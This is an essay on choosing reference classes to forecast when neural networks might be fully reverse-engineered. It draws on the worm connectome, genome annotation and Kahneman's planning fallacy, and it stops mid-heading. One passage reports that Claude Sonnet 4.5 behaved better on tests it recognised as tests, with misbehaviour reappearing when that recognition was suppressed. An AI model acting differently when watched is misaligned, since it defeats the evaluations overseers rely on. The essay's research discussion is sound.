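# Choosing reference classes for forecasting when neural networks could be reverse-engineered

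## What is being forecast, and what past cases can supply

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network's internal parts and computations produce its behaviour. Most of its results concern one behaviour of one network. Some researchers hope to reverse-engineer a whole network until nothing in it remains unexplained, which is called ambitious mechanistic interpretability. Nobody has done this for a large language model, and nobody knows how long it would take or whether it is possible.

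One way to forecast when neural networks could be reverse-engineered is to look at earlier attempts to understand complicated systems: the nervous system of a small worm, the human genome, the folding of proteins, and software whose source code was missing. Those attempts have taken from about two years to more than forty, and some are still going. The forecast depends on which of them the forecaster includes and on what counts as finishing.

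### What a trained network is

A neural network is a long calculation. It takes in text or an image as a list of numbers, then multiplies and adds them layer by layer, using many fixed numbers called weights. Between layers it applies a simple non-linear step, often one that turns every negative value into zero. The output is another list of numbers, which in a language model gives the probability of each possible next word. Developers write down this arithmetic, but the weights are set during training, by a procedure that adjusts them a little at a time until the outputs fit the training data. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) stress in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that people design only the training process, and in almost all cases do not understand the mechanisms it produces.

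Anyone who has the file of weights can therefore compute every intermediate value in the network exactly, on any input, but they don't know what those values mean. Reverse-engineering is the attempt to find out. Sharkey and colleagues divide the work into three steps: break the network into simpler parts, form a hypothesis about what each part does, and test the hypothesis. If the test fails, the researcher returns to one of the earlier steps. Even the first step is hard. Individual artificial neurons are the obvious parts to choose, but they are the wrong ones because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so giving each neuron a label would be misleading.

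*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, a paper from April 2026, describes mechanistic interpretability as guided by the belief that networks have a mechanistic description that humans can understand and that careful study can uncover. That belief could be false. If some networks have no such description, they will never be reverse-engineered, and a forecast has to give that outcome some probability.

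### What "fully understand" could mean

In late 2025, Leo Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI, said the ambitious goal was to "fully understand how neural networks work". He conceded that nobody has a fully rigorous definition of full understanding and that the goal might be impossible, and he proposed tracking progress with increasingly strict tests. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), describes the goal as a transparent, predictive theory of a model's internal algorithms. Proponents of this goal argue that partial understanding cannot rule out a hidden failure or a deceptive process in the unexamined parts of the model.

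A critic who replied to Gao considered three readings of his phrase. The first is that some particular human can answer any question about the system. This looks unattainable, because AI systems take in much of the world's detail and no human could hold it all. The second is that the human can answer any one question given plenty of time, loading the relevant detail as needed. But a perfect answer would still need an argument that no hidden structure elsewhere in the network overturns it, and that argument would again have to cover all the detail. The third is that good heuristic arguments are enough. The critic thought these hard to get in practice, partly because when a researcher disables one component of a network, others can take over its function. The critic added that anyone who weakens the goal this far is in effect doing pragmatic interpretability.

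Pragmatic interpretability means using whatever partial understanding helps with a definite task. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, in which Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had stopped pursuing complete reverse-engineering, gives an example from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests had dropped to 0% because the model had become better at recognising tests. Researchers subtracted a direction associated with that recognition from the model's internal activity, and the rate rose to roughly 8%. They did not need a full account of how the model recognises a test. The DeepMind team wrote that near-complete reverse-engineering still felt "far out of reach", but did not rule out achieving it with time and investment.

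The critic's second point is the strongest of the three. A claim that a model will never do X has to cover the whole network. The last point is weaker. Engineers find and repair faults in operating systems that nobody can hold entirely in mind, and an account of nearly all of a network's computation would differ from today's partial tools in much more than name. The two sides differ little in practice, since the critic wanted ambitious projects to continue as part of a wider portfolio. But their difference matters enormously to a forecaster, because on the strictest reading of "reverse-engineered" it will never happen, and on the loosest some of the work is already done.

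Sharkey and colleagues' definition of understanding does not settle what is being forecast. It covers the ability to use knowledge of a network's mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, "or to accomplish other practical goals". Because of the "or", a method that steers one behaviour of one model would meet the definition even if it did not help predict the model's behaviour.

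### Four milestones

A comparison with past cases needs finishing lines that a dated event can cross. Four of them apply to a worm or a genome as well as to a network:

1. Complete readout: people have recorded every part of the system and its connections or sequence.
2. Behavioural prediction: a model predicts what the system will do in conditions that its builders did not use to make the model.
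3. Mechanistic explanation: people can say, part by part, how the system produces its behaviour, and the account survives tests.
4. Editing to order: people can change or rebuild the system so that it does what they specify, with no unforeseen effects.

Gao's goal is closest to the third, applied to a whole network instead of a single behaviour. The first, a complete readout, takes no extra work for a neural network, because the file of weights is the readout and is available the day training ends. Biologists have had to work for years to get theirs, and that time has no counterpart in interpretability.

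The milestones can be far apart even for a very small network. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer (the type of network behind current chatbots) to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. By the dimensions they give, it has roughly 226,000 weights. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. At first it only memorised these, but after about 10,000 passes through the data its accuracy on the other pairs rose to nearly 100%.

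By then, the researchers had already reached the first two milestones. They had every weight, and the rule "add, then keep the remainder" predicted almost every answer. But they still didn't know how the network got its answers. It turned out to use trigonometry rather than adding and carrying as a person would.

Picture a dial with 113 marks. The network places each input number on the dial as an angle, which it stores as a sine and a cosine, and then uses the standard identities for the sine and cosine of a sum to find the angle that belongs to *a* + *b*. It does this at five different speeds of rotation. Each candidate answer *c* then gets a score:

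$$\text{score}(c)=\sum_{k}\alpha_k\cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi k\,(a+b-c)}{113}\right),\qquad k\in\{14,35,41,42,52\}$$

Here *k* is the speed and α<sub>k</sub> is its weight. When *c* is the right answer, every cosine equals 1 and the terms add up, whereas for a wrong answer they partly cancel. If all five speeds had a weight of 1, the right answer would score 5 and the number next to it would score about −2.

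Tests also supported the account, which makes it a full mechanistic explanation of a network that does one thing. The formula explains 95% of the variation in the network's actual output scores. When Nanda and colleagues deleted the five speeds, performance fell to chance, and when they deleted the other 95% of possible speeds, it improved slightly.

They could not have found this method from the behaviour alone. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) recounts that later researchers named it the "Clock" and found that other networks do the same addition by a different algorithm, the "Pizza". Two systems can therefore give the same answers but work differently inside. Interpretability researchers now set puzzles based on this. Bau Lab's *Max of List* (2026) gives contestants the weights of two small networks that find the largest number in a list with 100% accuracy, and asks only how the networks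 do it.

High accuracy can also make a prediction look better than it is. For *Can you reverse engineer our neural network*, the trading firm Jane Street built a network by hand, published all its weights, and designed it to output 0 on almost every input. Always predicting 0 would be nearly perfectly accurate but would miss the only inputs of interest. One university student spent many days solving the puzzle. He merged redundant parts to shrink the network from about two million nodes to 75,000, but still could not solve the rest by computer search. He then noticed that the layers repeated in 32 blocks, guessed that the network computed a hash (a scrambling function that is easy to compute but very hard to reverse), and confirmed that it was a common one called MD5. Even then he could not work out which input would produce a 1, so he tried pairs of English words until he found it.

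Reaching the third milestone does not guarantee reaching the fourth either. Barez and colleagues warn that researchers may identify a mechanism and confirm it by experiment, yet still be unable to control the behaviour reliably, and that an intervention that works in one model or setting may fail in another. The deletions in the modular-addition network broke it in the way the explanation predicted, but they did not show that researchers could make it add modulo 97 on request.

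### The curriculum committee

The usual example of how to forecast from past cases is the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's account of his own project in *Beware the ‘inside view’*. In the 1970s he assembled a team to write a curriculum and textbook on judgement and decision making for Israeli high schools. After a year of Friday meetings they had a detailed outline, a couple of chapters and a few trial lessons. He asked each member to write down privately how long it would take to deliver a finished draft to the Ministry of Education. The guesses ranged from one and a half to two and a half years and centred on two.

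He then asked Seymour Fox, a team member and the dean of the Hebrew University's School of Education, how other teams that had built a curriculum from scratch had fared from a comparable stage. Fox said that about 40% had never finished. Of those that did, he could recall none that took less than seven years or more than ten. Fox rated the present team slightly below average. He had known all this when he wrote down his own estimate, which was as hopeful as the rest. The team carried on anyway and finished the book eight years later. By then the ministry had lost interest, and nobody ever used it.

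Fox's other teams are a reference class, a set of past cases similar enough to a new one for their outcomes to help forecast it. The base rate is how often and how fast those teams finished. Forecasting from such a record is called taking the outside view. Taking the inside view means forecasting from the details of the case at hand, as the team did when it extrapolated from its first two chapters. Kahneman points out that those chapters were easier than the later ones, and that the team wrote them when its commitment was probably at its peak. No one could have planned for the divorces, illnesses and quarrels with bureaucracies that followed. Any one such event is improbable, but at least one is likely in a long project. The inside view leads people to underestimate how long their own plans will take, even when they know that similar plans overran. Kahneman and his collaborator Amos Tversky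 called this the planning fallacy.

The eight years fell within Fox's range, which makes the story more persuasive than it should be. Kahneman calls the accuracy a fluke and claims only that a well-chosen class shows roughly where the answer lies. Estimates based on such a class can still be far off. In 2004 consultants used the record of earlier projects to raise the budget of a planned Edinburgh tram line from £320 million to £400 million, which they gave an 80% chance of being enough. The line opened three years late and cost £628 million in 2004 prices.

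Fox's answer contained two numbers, and a forecast needs both: the share of cases that never finish, and the time taken by those that do. Write *f* for the first and *G*(*t*) for the fraction of finishers who are done by time *t*. The chance that a new case is finished by then is

$$P(\text{finished by } t)=(1-f)\,G(t)$$

If *f* is 40% and the finishers are spread evenly between seven and ten years (an assumption, since Fox gave only the range), the chance of having finished is zero at two and a half years, 20% at eight and 60% at ten, and it stays at 60% after that. The typical finisher takes eight and a half years, but it takes nine and a half for half of all teams to finish. If *f* is above 50%, fewer than half ever finish. The statement that "such projects take seven to ten years" leaves out *f*, which is more important than the range.

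The starting point also needs care. *Kahneman's Planning Anecdote* reproduces an earlier version of the story, written by Kahneman and Dan Lovallo, in which Kahneman asks how long the other teams took "from that point", meaning from a stage like the one his own team had reached after a year. The later version is less clear about whether the seven to ten years include that first year. A one-year difference matters little when forecasting a textbook, but in the history of a science the difference can be decades, because one writer may start counting at the first proposal and another at the first usable instrument.

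### Which class, and what to do with unfinished cases

Nobody in the room disputed that the curriculum teams Fox knew of were the right comparison, but people can usually dispute such a choice. Kahneman's project was also a textbook, a government commission and a part-time job for busy academics, and each of those classes has its own record of delay and failure. The logician John Venn described the difficulty in 1876 using the example of a consumptive Englishman aged fifty. The man's chance of living to sixty-one depends on whether he is grouped with Englishmen of fifty or with consumptives, and he belongs to both groups and to indefinitely many others. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. A trained network has a wiring diagram like a nervous system and a complete code like a genome, and it runs on a computer like any other program. Each likeness puts it in a different class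 with a different rate. Some rules for choosing a class are better than others, but none removes the need to choose.

Unfinished cases cause a separate difficulty. A case that has not yet reached the outcome is censored, meaning that only its minimum duration is known. For example, of ten teams that match Fox's figures, four might give up and six finish after 7, 7.5, 8, 8.5, 9.5 and 10 years. A surveyor who checks just after year eight finds three finished, four disbanded and three still writing. Leaving out the three still writing makes the average time to finish 7.5 years instead of the true 8.4, and the failure share four in seven, or 57%, instead of 40%. Counting them as failures is worse, because it raises the failure share to 70%. The surveyor should instead record each of them as "more than eight years" and let that limit what *f* and *G* can be.

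Curriculum teams that fail eventually disband, but researchers seldom announce that they have given up on a scientific problem, so outsiders can't tell an effort that will never succeed from one that is merely slow. The time already spent does provide some evidence. If Fox's failed teams had never admitted failure, a team still at work after nine years would have had a two-in-three chance of never finishing, up from 40% at the start. But that calculation depends on knowing that every team that finishes does so within ten years, and the sciences have no such limit. Biologists published the wiring of a worm's nervous system in 1986, and nobody has yet used it to produce a working simulation of the animal. That case can only be recorded as "forty years or more", which is compatible with success next year and with no success ever.

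## Case history: the worm's nervous system, mapped in 1986 and still not simulated

The worm is *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a transparent roundworm about a millimetre long. The adult hermaphrodite has 302 neurons, and biologists can find the same ones in every individual. According to a history of worm simulation in the magazine Asterisk (2025), the biologist Sydney Brenner chose the species in the 1970s for its simplicity and small size. In 1986 John White and others in Brenner's group published a nearly complete map of the connections between the neurons, now called a connectome. They cut worms into very thin slices, photographed the slices with an electron microscope and traced each nerve fibre from one photograph to the next. The work took more than a decade and recorded several thousand synapses, the contacts through which neurons signal to each other.

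The 1986 map combined parts of five worms. Varshney and colleagues (2011) pointed out in *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network* that it also left a major gap in the nerve cord along the belly. Some later researchers had filled the gap by assuming, without justification, that a few traced neurons were typical of others. Maps of the whole animal, in both sexes and with the muscles included, arrived only in 2019. A forecaster could therefore defend either 1986 or 2019 as the single date for the complete readout.

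### Models built on the map

Jeff Kaufman reviewed the field in *Whole Brain Emulation* (2011), a post on the forum LessWrong. He estimated that computers had been able to handle 302 neurons for at least as long as the map had existed, so computing power was not the obstacle. He expected to find a working simulation but found only partial models, mostly from 1997 to 2005, which covered single abilities such as responding to touch or steering towards a chemical.

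The earliest notable model was Ernst Niebur and Paul Erdös's 1991 account of how the worm crawls. In the late 1990s a team at the University of Oregon and another in Japan published plans for more ambitious models, but neither succeeded. A group at Hiroshima University got further in 2004 with a simulated worm that reacted to a virtual poke on the head. The group knew the wiring but not the electrical properties of the connections, so it used machine learning to find values that made the simulated worm react as a real one would. The model therefore did not rest entirely on biology, as Asterisk notes.

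OpenWorm began on 1 January 2010, when the engineer Giovanni Idili tweeted a new year's resolution to simulate the whole worm brain. Stephen Larson, a neuroscience graduate student in San Diego, noticed the tweet, and by early 2011 the two had gathered a team to build a complete, open-source model of the animal. The volunteers entered all 302 neurons in a standard description language, used good existing work on the physics of swimming, and began to list the ion channels (the pores that carry electrical current) in each neuron. In 2015 Larson told CNN that the project was only 20 to 30% of the way to its goal. The project still exists, but Asterisk reports no substantial progress towards a whole-brain simulation in the following ten years.

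David Dalrymple, then at MIT, thought OpenWorm was using the wrong data, because its anatomy came from dead worms. He compared a connectome to a circuit diagram with everything erased but the wires. His own project, Nemaload, relied on optogenetics, a technique that makes neurons respond to light. He wanted an automated machine to stimulate individual neurons in a living worm thousands of times and record what the rest did, while statistical software chose each next stimulus. He abandoned the project in 2012.

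### What a wiring diagram leaves out

A simple model of a single neuron shows how much Dalrymple's wires-only diagram lacks. Let *V*<sub>i</sub> be the voltage of neuron *i*. Then

$$C_i\frac{dV_i}{dt}=-g_i\,(V_i-E_i)+\sum_j w_{ij}\,s(V_j)+m_i(t)$$

The left side is the rate at which the voltage changes, multiplied by the cell's capacity to store charge. The first term on the right pulls the voltage back towards its resting value *E*<sub>i</sub>, at a speed that depends on how leaky the membrane is. The sum adds the effect of every other neuron *j*, where *s* converts the sender's voltage into a signal and *w*<sub>ij</sub> is the sign and strength of the connection. The last term covers chemical signals that arrive by other routes. Researchers can learn from the connectome which of the *w*<sub>ij</sub> can differ from zero, and the number of contacts between two cells roughly indicates the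 strength of their connection. They have to find everything else some other way. An artificial network's weight file already contains the corresponding numbers.

Even with two neurons, activity depends on whether each connection excites or inhibits, and how strongly. Suppose each neuron connects to the other with a strength of 0.5, their responses are proportional to their inputs, and an experimenter applies a constant input of one unit to the first. If both connections excite, the first neuron settles at 1.33 and the second at 0.67. If the second neuron inhibits the first, they settle at 0.80 and 0.40. If both inhibit, the second settles at −0.67, below where it started. With two excitatory connections of strength 1.1, the activity grows without limit. The wiring diagram is identical in all four cases. *The time is ripe to reverse engineer an entire nervous system* (Haspel, Baker and colleagues,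 2023) quotes two neuroscientists who wrote in 2013 that nobody could go "from the wiring diagram to the dynamics of even two neurons".

Researchers can estimate whether a connection excites or inhibits from the genes that the two cells express, but the estimate can be wrong. For example, the neuron AFD can inhibit its partner AIY with the transmitter glutamate, but its overall effect is to excite AIY because it also releases peptides (small protein-like molecules).

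The map also lacks the neurons' membrane properties. A cell's shape and its capacity to store charge affect how signals travel through it, but slices of dead tissue do not reveal its electrical behaviour. For decades, the only way to measure that behaviour was patch clamping, in which an experimenter places an electrode on each cell by hand. With effort, this works for about three neurons at once.

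Neurons also send signals that do not cross synapses. They release peptides that drift through the surrounding fluid and act on any cell with the right receptor. UKRI's *First wireless map of worm’s nervous system revealed* describes how a group charted this second network in 2023 and found that each neuron has, on average, more peptide connections than synaptic ones.

Finally, worms can learn to associate a temperature with food and seek it out. They do this without growing new neurons or connections, so the strengths of existing connections must change. In a 2014 follow-up, Kaufman pointed out that every simulation so far had used fixed connection strengths and that none had taken them from an individual worm. As a demanding test, he proposed training two groups of worms to respond to the same stimulus in opposite ways, scanning both, and checking whether the simulated worms differ as the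 real ones do.

### Measuring how signals travel

Andrew Leifer's laboratory at Princeton eventually ran an experiment of the kind Dalrymple had wanted, reported in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans* (Randi, Sharma and colleagues, 2023). The researchers bred worms whose neurons carried a protein that activates the cell under light, a second protein that glows more brightly when the cell is active, and coloured labels that identify each cell. They held a worm still under a microscope, stimulated one neuron for a fraction of a second, recorded the others, and stimulated another neuron 30 seconds later. They did this for up to 40 minutes in each of 113 worms. The recordings covered 23,433 pairs of neurons, or 66% of the possible pairs in the head. According to Medical Xpress (2023), the project took seven years from conception to completion.

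About 6% of the pairs (1,310) passed a strict test for a reliable response. This is a minimum, because many other pairs seemed to respond, but too inconsistently to pass. More awkwardly, a large fraction of the pairs with a direct synapse reliably showed no response.

This does not by itself contradict the wiring, since signals along one path can cancel signals along another. To allow for that, Randi and colleagues simulated the whole network. They took the strengths from the anatomy and the signs from gene expression, made standard assumptions about timing, stimulated each simulated neuron and compared the predicted responses with the real ones. They scored the match with

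$$R^2=1-\frac{\sum(\text{measured}-\text{predicted})^2}{\sum(\text{measured}-\text{average})^2}$$

which equals 1 for perfect prediction and 0 for a forecaster who writes down the average response for every pair. The anatomical model scored below 0. It did contain some information, in that pairs with a large predicted response tended to have larger measured ones, but as a prediction of how much each neuron would respond it was worse than no model.

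The team then looked for the cause of the mismatch. First they let software choose the best sign and strength for every connection on the map, without adding any new connections. The fit improved but remained poor. Then they repeated the measurements in 18 mutant worms that lack a protein needed to release peptides outside synapses. The wiring predicted responses in these worms better than in worms without the mutation, though still poorly. Wrong connection strengths and signalling outside synapses therefore each explain part of the mismatch, but much of it remains unexplained. Some of the rest may be due to variation, because the response between the same two neurons could differ in size, timing or even sign between trials or worms. The worms were also immobilised, and were less active than normal to begin with.

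Two later papers from the same laboratory bear on how useful the wiring map is. Dvali, Seguin and colleagues (2024) compared the large-scale organisation of the wiring and signalling maps in *Diverging network architecture of the C. elegans connectome and signaling network*. Groups of neurons that are densely wired together mostly did not match the groups that signal to one another. The exception was the pharynx, the worm's feeding organ, whose neurons form a separate community on both maps. The best-connected neurons also differed between the maps, apart from a pair involved in crawling backwards.

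In *Bridging the gap between the connectome and whole-brain activity in C. elegans*, Creamer, Leifer and colleagues (2024) asked a different question and got a more encouraging answer. They trained a model on part of the recorded activity and allowed it to use only the connections in the wiring diagram. The model predicted the activity of neurons it had not seen from the activity of the others. It also captured responses between neurons with no direct synapse by passing signals through several cells. It did much worse with a shuffled wiring diagram that had the same number of connections, and adding connections that the real diagram lacks did not help.

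The shuffled control is the best evidence that the wiring matters, because it changes only which neurons connect. The result is also compatible with the 2023 failure, since the 2023 anatomical model had to get its connection strengths from the slices, whereas this one learned them from living worms. This suggests that a connectome narrows the set of models worth fitting, but that the connection strengths have to come from recordings of activity. However, the model has passed tests on data from only one kind of experiment, and it predicts the activity of neurons rather than what a worm will do. A model can also predict well without its builders being able to explain the worm. Hannes Buelow, a neuroscientist who was not involved, told The Transmitter in *Worms help untangle brain structure/function mystery* (2025) that only the model knows where the causality comes from.

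### A forecast that can be scored

When Kaufman's review came out in 2011, Dalrymple replied that he expected to be finished with the worm in two to three years and would be "Extremely Surprised" if the problem were still open in 2020. Another reader asked for numbers, and he gave a 76% probability of a complete functional simulation by 8 June 2014 and 99.8% by 1 January 2020. *Whole Brain Emulation* (2021), a LessWrong post subtitled *No Progress on C. elegans After 10 Years*, reproduces these figures.

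Neither of Dalrymple's predictions came true. The Brier score, a standard measure of forecast accuracy, is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not). A perfect forecast scores 0, a 50% forecast scores 0.25, and complete certainty in the wrong outcome scores 1. Dalrymple's forecasts score 0.58 and 0.996. He never said how to judge whether a simulation was "complete", but both forecasts were wrong by any reasonable standard.

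The discussion at the time resembled that of Kahneman's curriculum committee. One reader objected that 99.8% left only 0.2% for every event that might stop the work, including the collapse of civilisation. Dalrymple divided the 0.2% into 0.04% for some disruption of neuroscience and 0.16% for the worm being so hard to emulate that it took eight years. He readily agreed that his estimate was probably a case of the planning fallacy, and said that knowing about the fallacy did not make it go away. Another reader considered how the plans of first-year doctoral students usually turn out and gave a 90% chance that there would be no emulation by 2015, a forecast that scores 0.01.

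Dalrymple understood the science well. He said progress would need thousands of perturbations in living animals, and the 2023 atlas supports this. He was wrong only about how long it would take. People retell his forecast because it was so far off, so it is poor evidence of how far off experts usually are.

Kaufman based his own forecast for the human brain on the worm. He assumed that simulating the worm would take another ten years, or 35 in all, that a human brain would require about a hundred times as much discovery, and that early success would attract ten times the effort. That gives 350 years. The ten years ran out in 2021, and the other two factors were guesses, so the estimate depends more on the scaling factors than on the worm.

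### Why it has taken so long

Haspel and colleagues blame missing data, writing that "data was the limiting factor all along." Many different combinations of neuronal properties can produce the same behaviour, so researchers can't infer the properties of a worm's neurons from how it crawls. They have to measure those properties, and until recently they couldn't do so on the necessary scale. The sensor proteins that made whole-brain recording practical, and the microscopes fast enough to use them well, date from 2013 to 2015. Events since then fit this explanation. The atlas appeared in 2023, and within about a year a model trained on it was predicting the activity of neurons left out of its training data.

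The 2021 post's subtitle led readers to argue about whether the data took so long because of a lack of money. One reader argued that ten years without success mean little if almost nobody was trying. He asked whether a hundred people with a budget of millions had run into some unexpected difficulty, or whether there had never been an effort of that size. He compared the delay to that of rockets that land on their tails. Airliners were landing automatically in 1964, but SpaceX did not land a booster until 2015, and he thought the gap reflected a lack of investment. Another reader replied that an experimental rocket, the DC-X, had landed that way in 1993 on a budget of about $60 million. If anything, this supports the first reader's argument, because the landing worked when someone paid for it earlier.

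Dalrymple has said that with $1 million of seed money he would not have had to cancel the project when he did. Protocol Labs records that it did receive personal grants from Larry Page of Google and Peter Thiel of PayPal, and that it led to a paper in *Nature Methods*. He has also said that this kind of work suits an academic career badly, which would deter people even where money was available. Projects on larger brains received more money, including about €1 billion for the European Union's Human Brain Project.

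The objection about funding is a good reason for a forecaster to give less weight to years in which only a handful of people worked on the problem, since those years are weaker evidence of difficulty than years of concentrated effort. But a lack of funding cannot explain the whole delay. The atlas has four authors and took seven years, more than twice what Dalrymple allowed for the entire job, and it maps only average responses in the head of a motionless worm. A million dollars in 2012 also could not have bought the necessary sensors, because they did not exist yet.

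The explanation that researchers used the wrong method fits the early years best. The Hiroshima group fitted its model to behaviour and OpenWorm started from anatomy, and neither approach could have recovered the missing numbers. But at least one person was publicly proposing the right method from 2011, and nobody published a head-wide map made with it for another twelve years.

There is also direct evidence that the problem is hard. In 2023, the wiring was a poor predictor even with the best-fitting connection strengths. Haspel and colleagues add that a single worm neuron can carry separate signals in different parts of the cell, and that wiring varies between worms with the same set of neurons. Every current method averages over many worms, which is a known risk because, in work on single neurons, averaging measurements from several healthy cells has produced a description of a cell that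 would not function.

Missing data seems to be the immediate reason the worm has not been simulated, and funding and career incentives explain much of why the data stayed missing. The first large dataset has not been enough because the problem is also hard. Simulation has been an open problem for 40 years if we count from the wiring diagram, but for only 11 to 13 if we count from the arrival of the necessary tools between 2013 and 2015. On the second count, the earlier decades show only that people could not yet make a serious attempt.

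### Worm and fly models up to 2026

Haspel and 36 colleagues take the second view in a new proposal. They would treat each neuron as a function from inputs to output, measure all 302 functions by stimulating neurons singly and in combination, and reassemble them inside a simulated body. Automated channels would place ten paralysed worms at a time under a microscope. One set-up would process about 50,000 worms a year, over 400 times as many as the atlas used, which they consider enough to test all of the roughly 90,000 pairs of neurons in that time.

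That one year is an inside-view estimate of the time needed to run the experiments, and it excludes building and debugging the equipment. The definition of success is more useful. A thousand simulated worms, varying as real ones do, should react to any stimulation as a thousand real worms would, and they should crawl, feed, defecate and lay eggs. The definition leaves out learning because learning takes longer than the recordings last, so a model could meet it and still fail Kaufman's test with the two trained groups.

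Two of the signatories, Edward Boyden and Konrad Kording, repeated the case in *Whole-brain, bottom-up neuroscience*, published in The Transmitter in October 2025. They proposed the worm as a test bed for a "first actual attempt" at a model built up from molecules, wires and neurons. If they are right that nobody has made such an attempt, there has been less failure in the forty years since the worm was mapped than there seems to have been.

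Meanwhile the data have improved. According to Scientific American, Steven Flavell's group at MIT has recorded more than 150 neurons, about half the total, in freely moving worms. Newer models use such measurements but tend to cover only part of the animal. For example, *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* simulates a core set of neurons that control movement and compares its responses with those in the Princeton atlas. *Synchronization properties in C. elegans*, another recent paper, still describes the exact relationship between wiring, activity and behaviour as "unresolved".

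The fruit fly is a partial counterexample. In October 2024 the FlyWire consortium published the connectome of an adult fly, with about 140,000 neurons. Philip Shiu, a researcher on the project, built a very simple model from it without anyone first spending decades measuring membranes. When he activated the simulated neurons that sense sugar, the model predicted that the neurons that extend the fly's proboscis would fire, as they do in a real fly. Other researchers have used the model to predict activity involved in taste, grooming and walking.

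The most likely reason is that these questions are easier. Which cells fire when a fly tastes sugar may depend mostly on a few strong pathways, so rough guesses about their strength would be enough, whereas the Princeton team asked how much each neuron would respond to every other. Shiu calls the model extremely simplified, and The Transmitter reports that some cells in the fly's visual system do not respond as the connectome predicts. A forecaster who counts predicting some responses as success would record the fly as taking roughly zero years after the map, while one who requires predicting the whole animal's behaviour would record both the fly and the worm as unfinished.

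A lifelike simulated body is not much evidence either way, since even the tuned Hiroshima worm flinched when poked. Reviewers at *eLife* made a similar complaint about the field when they welcomed *The digital sphinx*, a paper on whether a worm brain can control a fly body, as a counterpoint to growing "sensationalism" about simulated animals.

### The worm's record on the four milestones

The worm's scores on mechanistic explanation and editing to order depend on whether one asks about a circuit or the whole animal. Biologists have worked out parts of the circuits for several behaviours, but Emmons (2024) writes in *Comprehensive analysis of the C. elegans connectome reveals novel circuits and functions* that the circuits underlying behaviour remain incompletely described and that the functions of many neurons are still unknown. Researchers can make a worm reverse by activating a neuron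 called AVA, as Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2022) did to check their own light-sensitive worms in the preprint *Neural signal propagation atlas of C. elegans*. However, this only triggers a behaviour the worm already has, which is much less than redesigning its nervous system to a specification.

| Milestone | Status in 2026 | Entry in a table of durations |
|---|---|---|
| Complete readout | Reached in 1986 for a nearly complete map, and in 2019 for the whole animal | More than a decade of work to the first map |
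| Behavioural prediction | Partial since 2024, for the activity of unseen neurons; not reached for the behaviour of the whole worm | More than 40 years from the 1986 map, censored |
| Mechanistic explanation | Partial for some circuits; not reached for the whole nervous system | More than 40 years, censored |
| Editing to order | Not reached | More than 40 years, censored |

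## Case history: from genome sequence to what the genes do

Unlike the worm's wiring diagram, which left out most of the numbers that govern its neurons, a finished genome sequence is a complete record of the DNA, but biologists still have to find out what most of that DNA does. DNA is a long chain of four kinds of chemical unit, usually written as letters, and a genome is all of an organism's DNA. A gene, in the narrow sense, is a stretch of DNA that encodes a protein. The cell copies the stretch into RNA, a related molecule, and builds the protein from the copy. Anyone with the sequence can work out which protein a gene encodes, but that does not tell them what the protein is for.

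The international Human Genome Project worked out nearly all of the roughly 3 billion letters of human DNA between 1990 and 2003, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Human Genome’s Tangled Physicality May Confound AI*. Its two original goals, quoted in *The status of the human gene catalogue*, were to analyse the structure of human DNA and to locate every human gene. Researchers fully met the first only in 2022, with a sequence that had no gaps, and have not met the second. The project originally estimated more than 100,000 protein-coding genes, and *A high-stringency blueprint of the human proteome* puts the present number at just under 20,000. That list is provisional, since *More than 2,500 coding genes in the human reference gene set* (2024) reports that the status of those genes is still unsettled.

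Biologists expected a full genome sequence to speed up later research. In 1996, baker's yeast became the first organism with a cell nucleus to have its genome sequenced. Tantoso, Eisenhaber and colleagues (2023) recall in *Did the early full genome sequencing of yeast boost gene function discovery?* that supporters foresaw "a new microbiology" in which researchers would study whole networks of genes together. The two drafts of the human genome published in 2001 already gave a known or predicted function for about 40% and 58% of the genes. But Feuermann and colleagues (2025) point out in *A compendium of human gene functions derived from evolutionary modelling* that the drafts assigned most of those genes only a single broad category, with no link to an experiment that supported it.

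### What counts as knowing a gene's function

Sinha, Eisenhaber and colleagues (2018) distinguish three levels of function in *Darkness in the Human Gene and Protein Function Space*. Molecular function is the chemistry a protein carries out, such as cutting a particular bond. Cellular function is the process this chemistry contributes to, and phenotypic function is the effect on the organism.

Biologists can discover a protein decades before they learn what it does. GAA1, discovered in 1995, belongs to a complex that attaches other proteins to fatty anchors. Biologists took about 20 years and some 15 more papers to establish that GAA1 is the part that makes the bond between protein and anchor. For PIG-K, another protein in the same complex, they needed less than three years and five papers to find the protein, its location and its function.

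The number of unknown genes therefore depends on how much biologists must know about a gene to count it as known. For fission yeast, a relative of baker's yeast, the database PomBase publishes several counts for the same date. *PomBase in 2026* (Carme, Rutherford and colleagues, 2026) classes a gene as unknown if nobody has linked it to even a broad biological process. By that rule, 616 of the 5,058 protein-coding genes were unknown in December 2025, or 12%. However, biologists have inferred many of the other genes' roles from similar genes in other species. Only 2,732 genes have a role published from experiments on fission yeast itself, so 46% fail this stricter test. PomBase has also begun to draw causal models of the cell, which record how each protein's activity affects the next one's. These models include 1,296 proteins so far, so 74% are still missing, partly because PomBase only released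 its first models in January 2025.

The count for the gut bacterium *E. coli* varies similarly with the kind of evidence included. *The y-ome defines the 35% of Escherichia coli genes* (Ghatak, King and colleagues, 2019) found no experimental evidence of function for 1,600 of its 4,623 genes. Only 111 genes, or about 2%, had no evidence of any kind.

Catalogues also contain errors unrelated to the definition. *Affinage*, a 2026 project that compiles a record of each human gene's mechanism from published papers, gives the example of LENG8. The protein database UniProt listed no function for it, although five papers on its mechanism had appeared in 2025 and 2026. The number of unknown genes can also fall without anyone learning what those genes do. The science writer Carl Zimmer reported in *You don’t miss those 8000 genes, do you?* that the number of unexplained human genes had fallen by about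 7,000 in six years, to 5,898. Some of that drop came from shortening the list, because the total number of human genes fell by more than 8,000 in the same period as many sequences turned out not to be separate working genes.

### How fast the list has filled up

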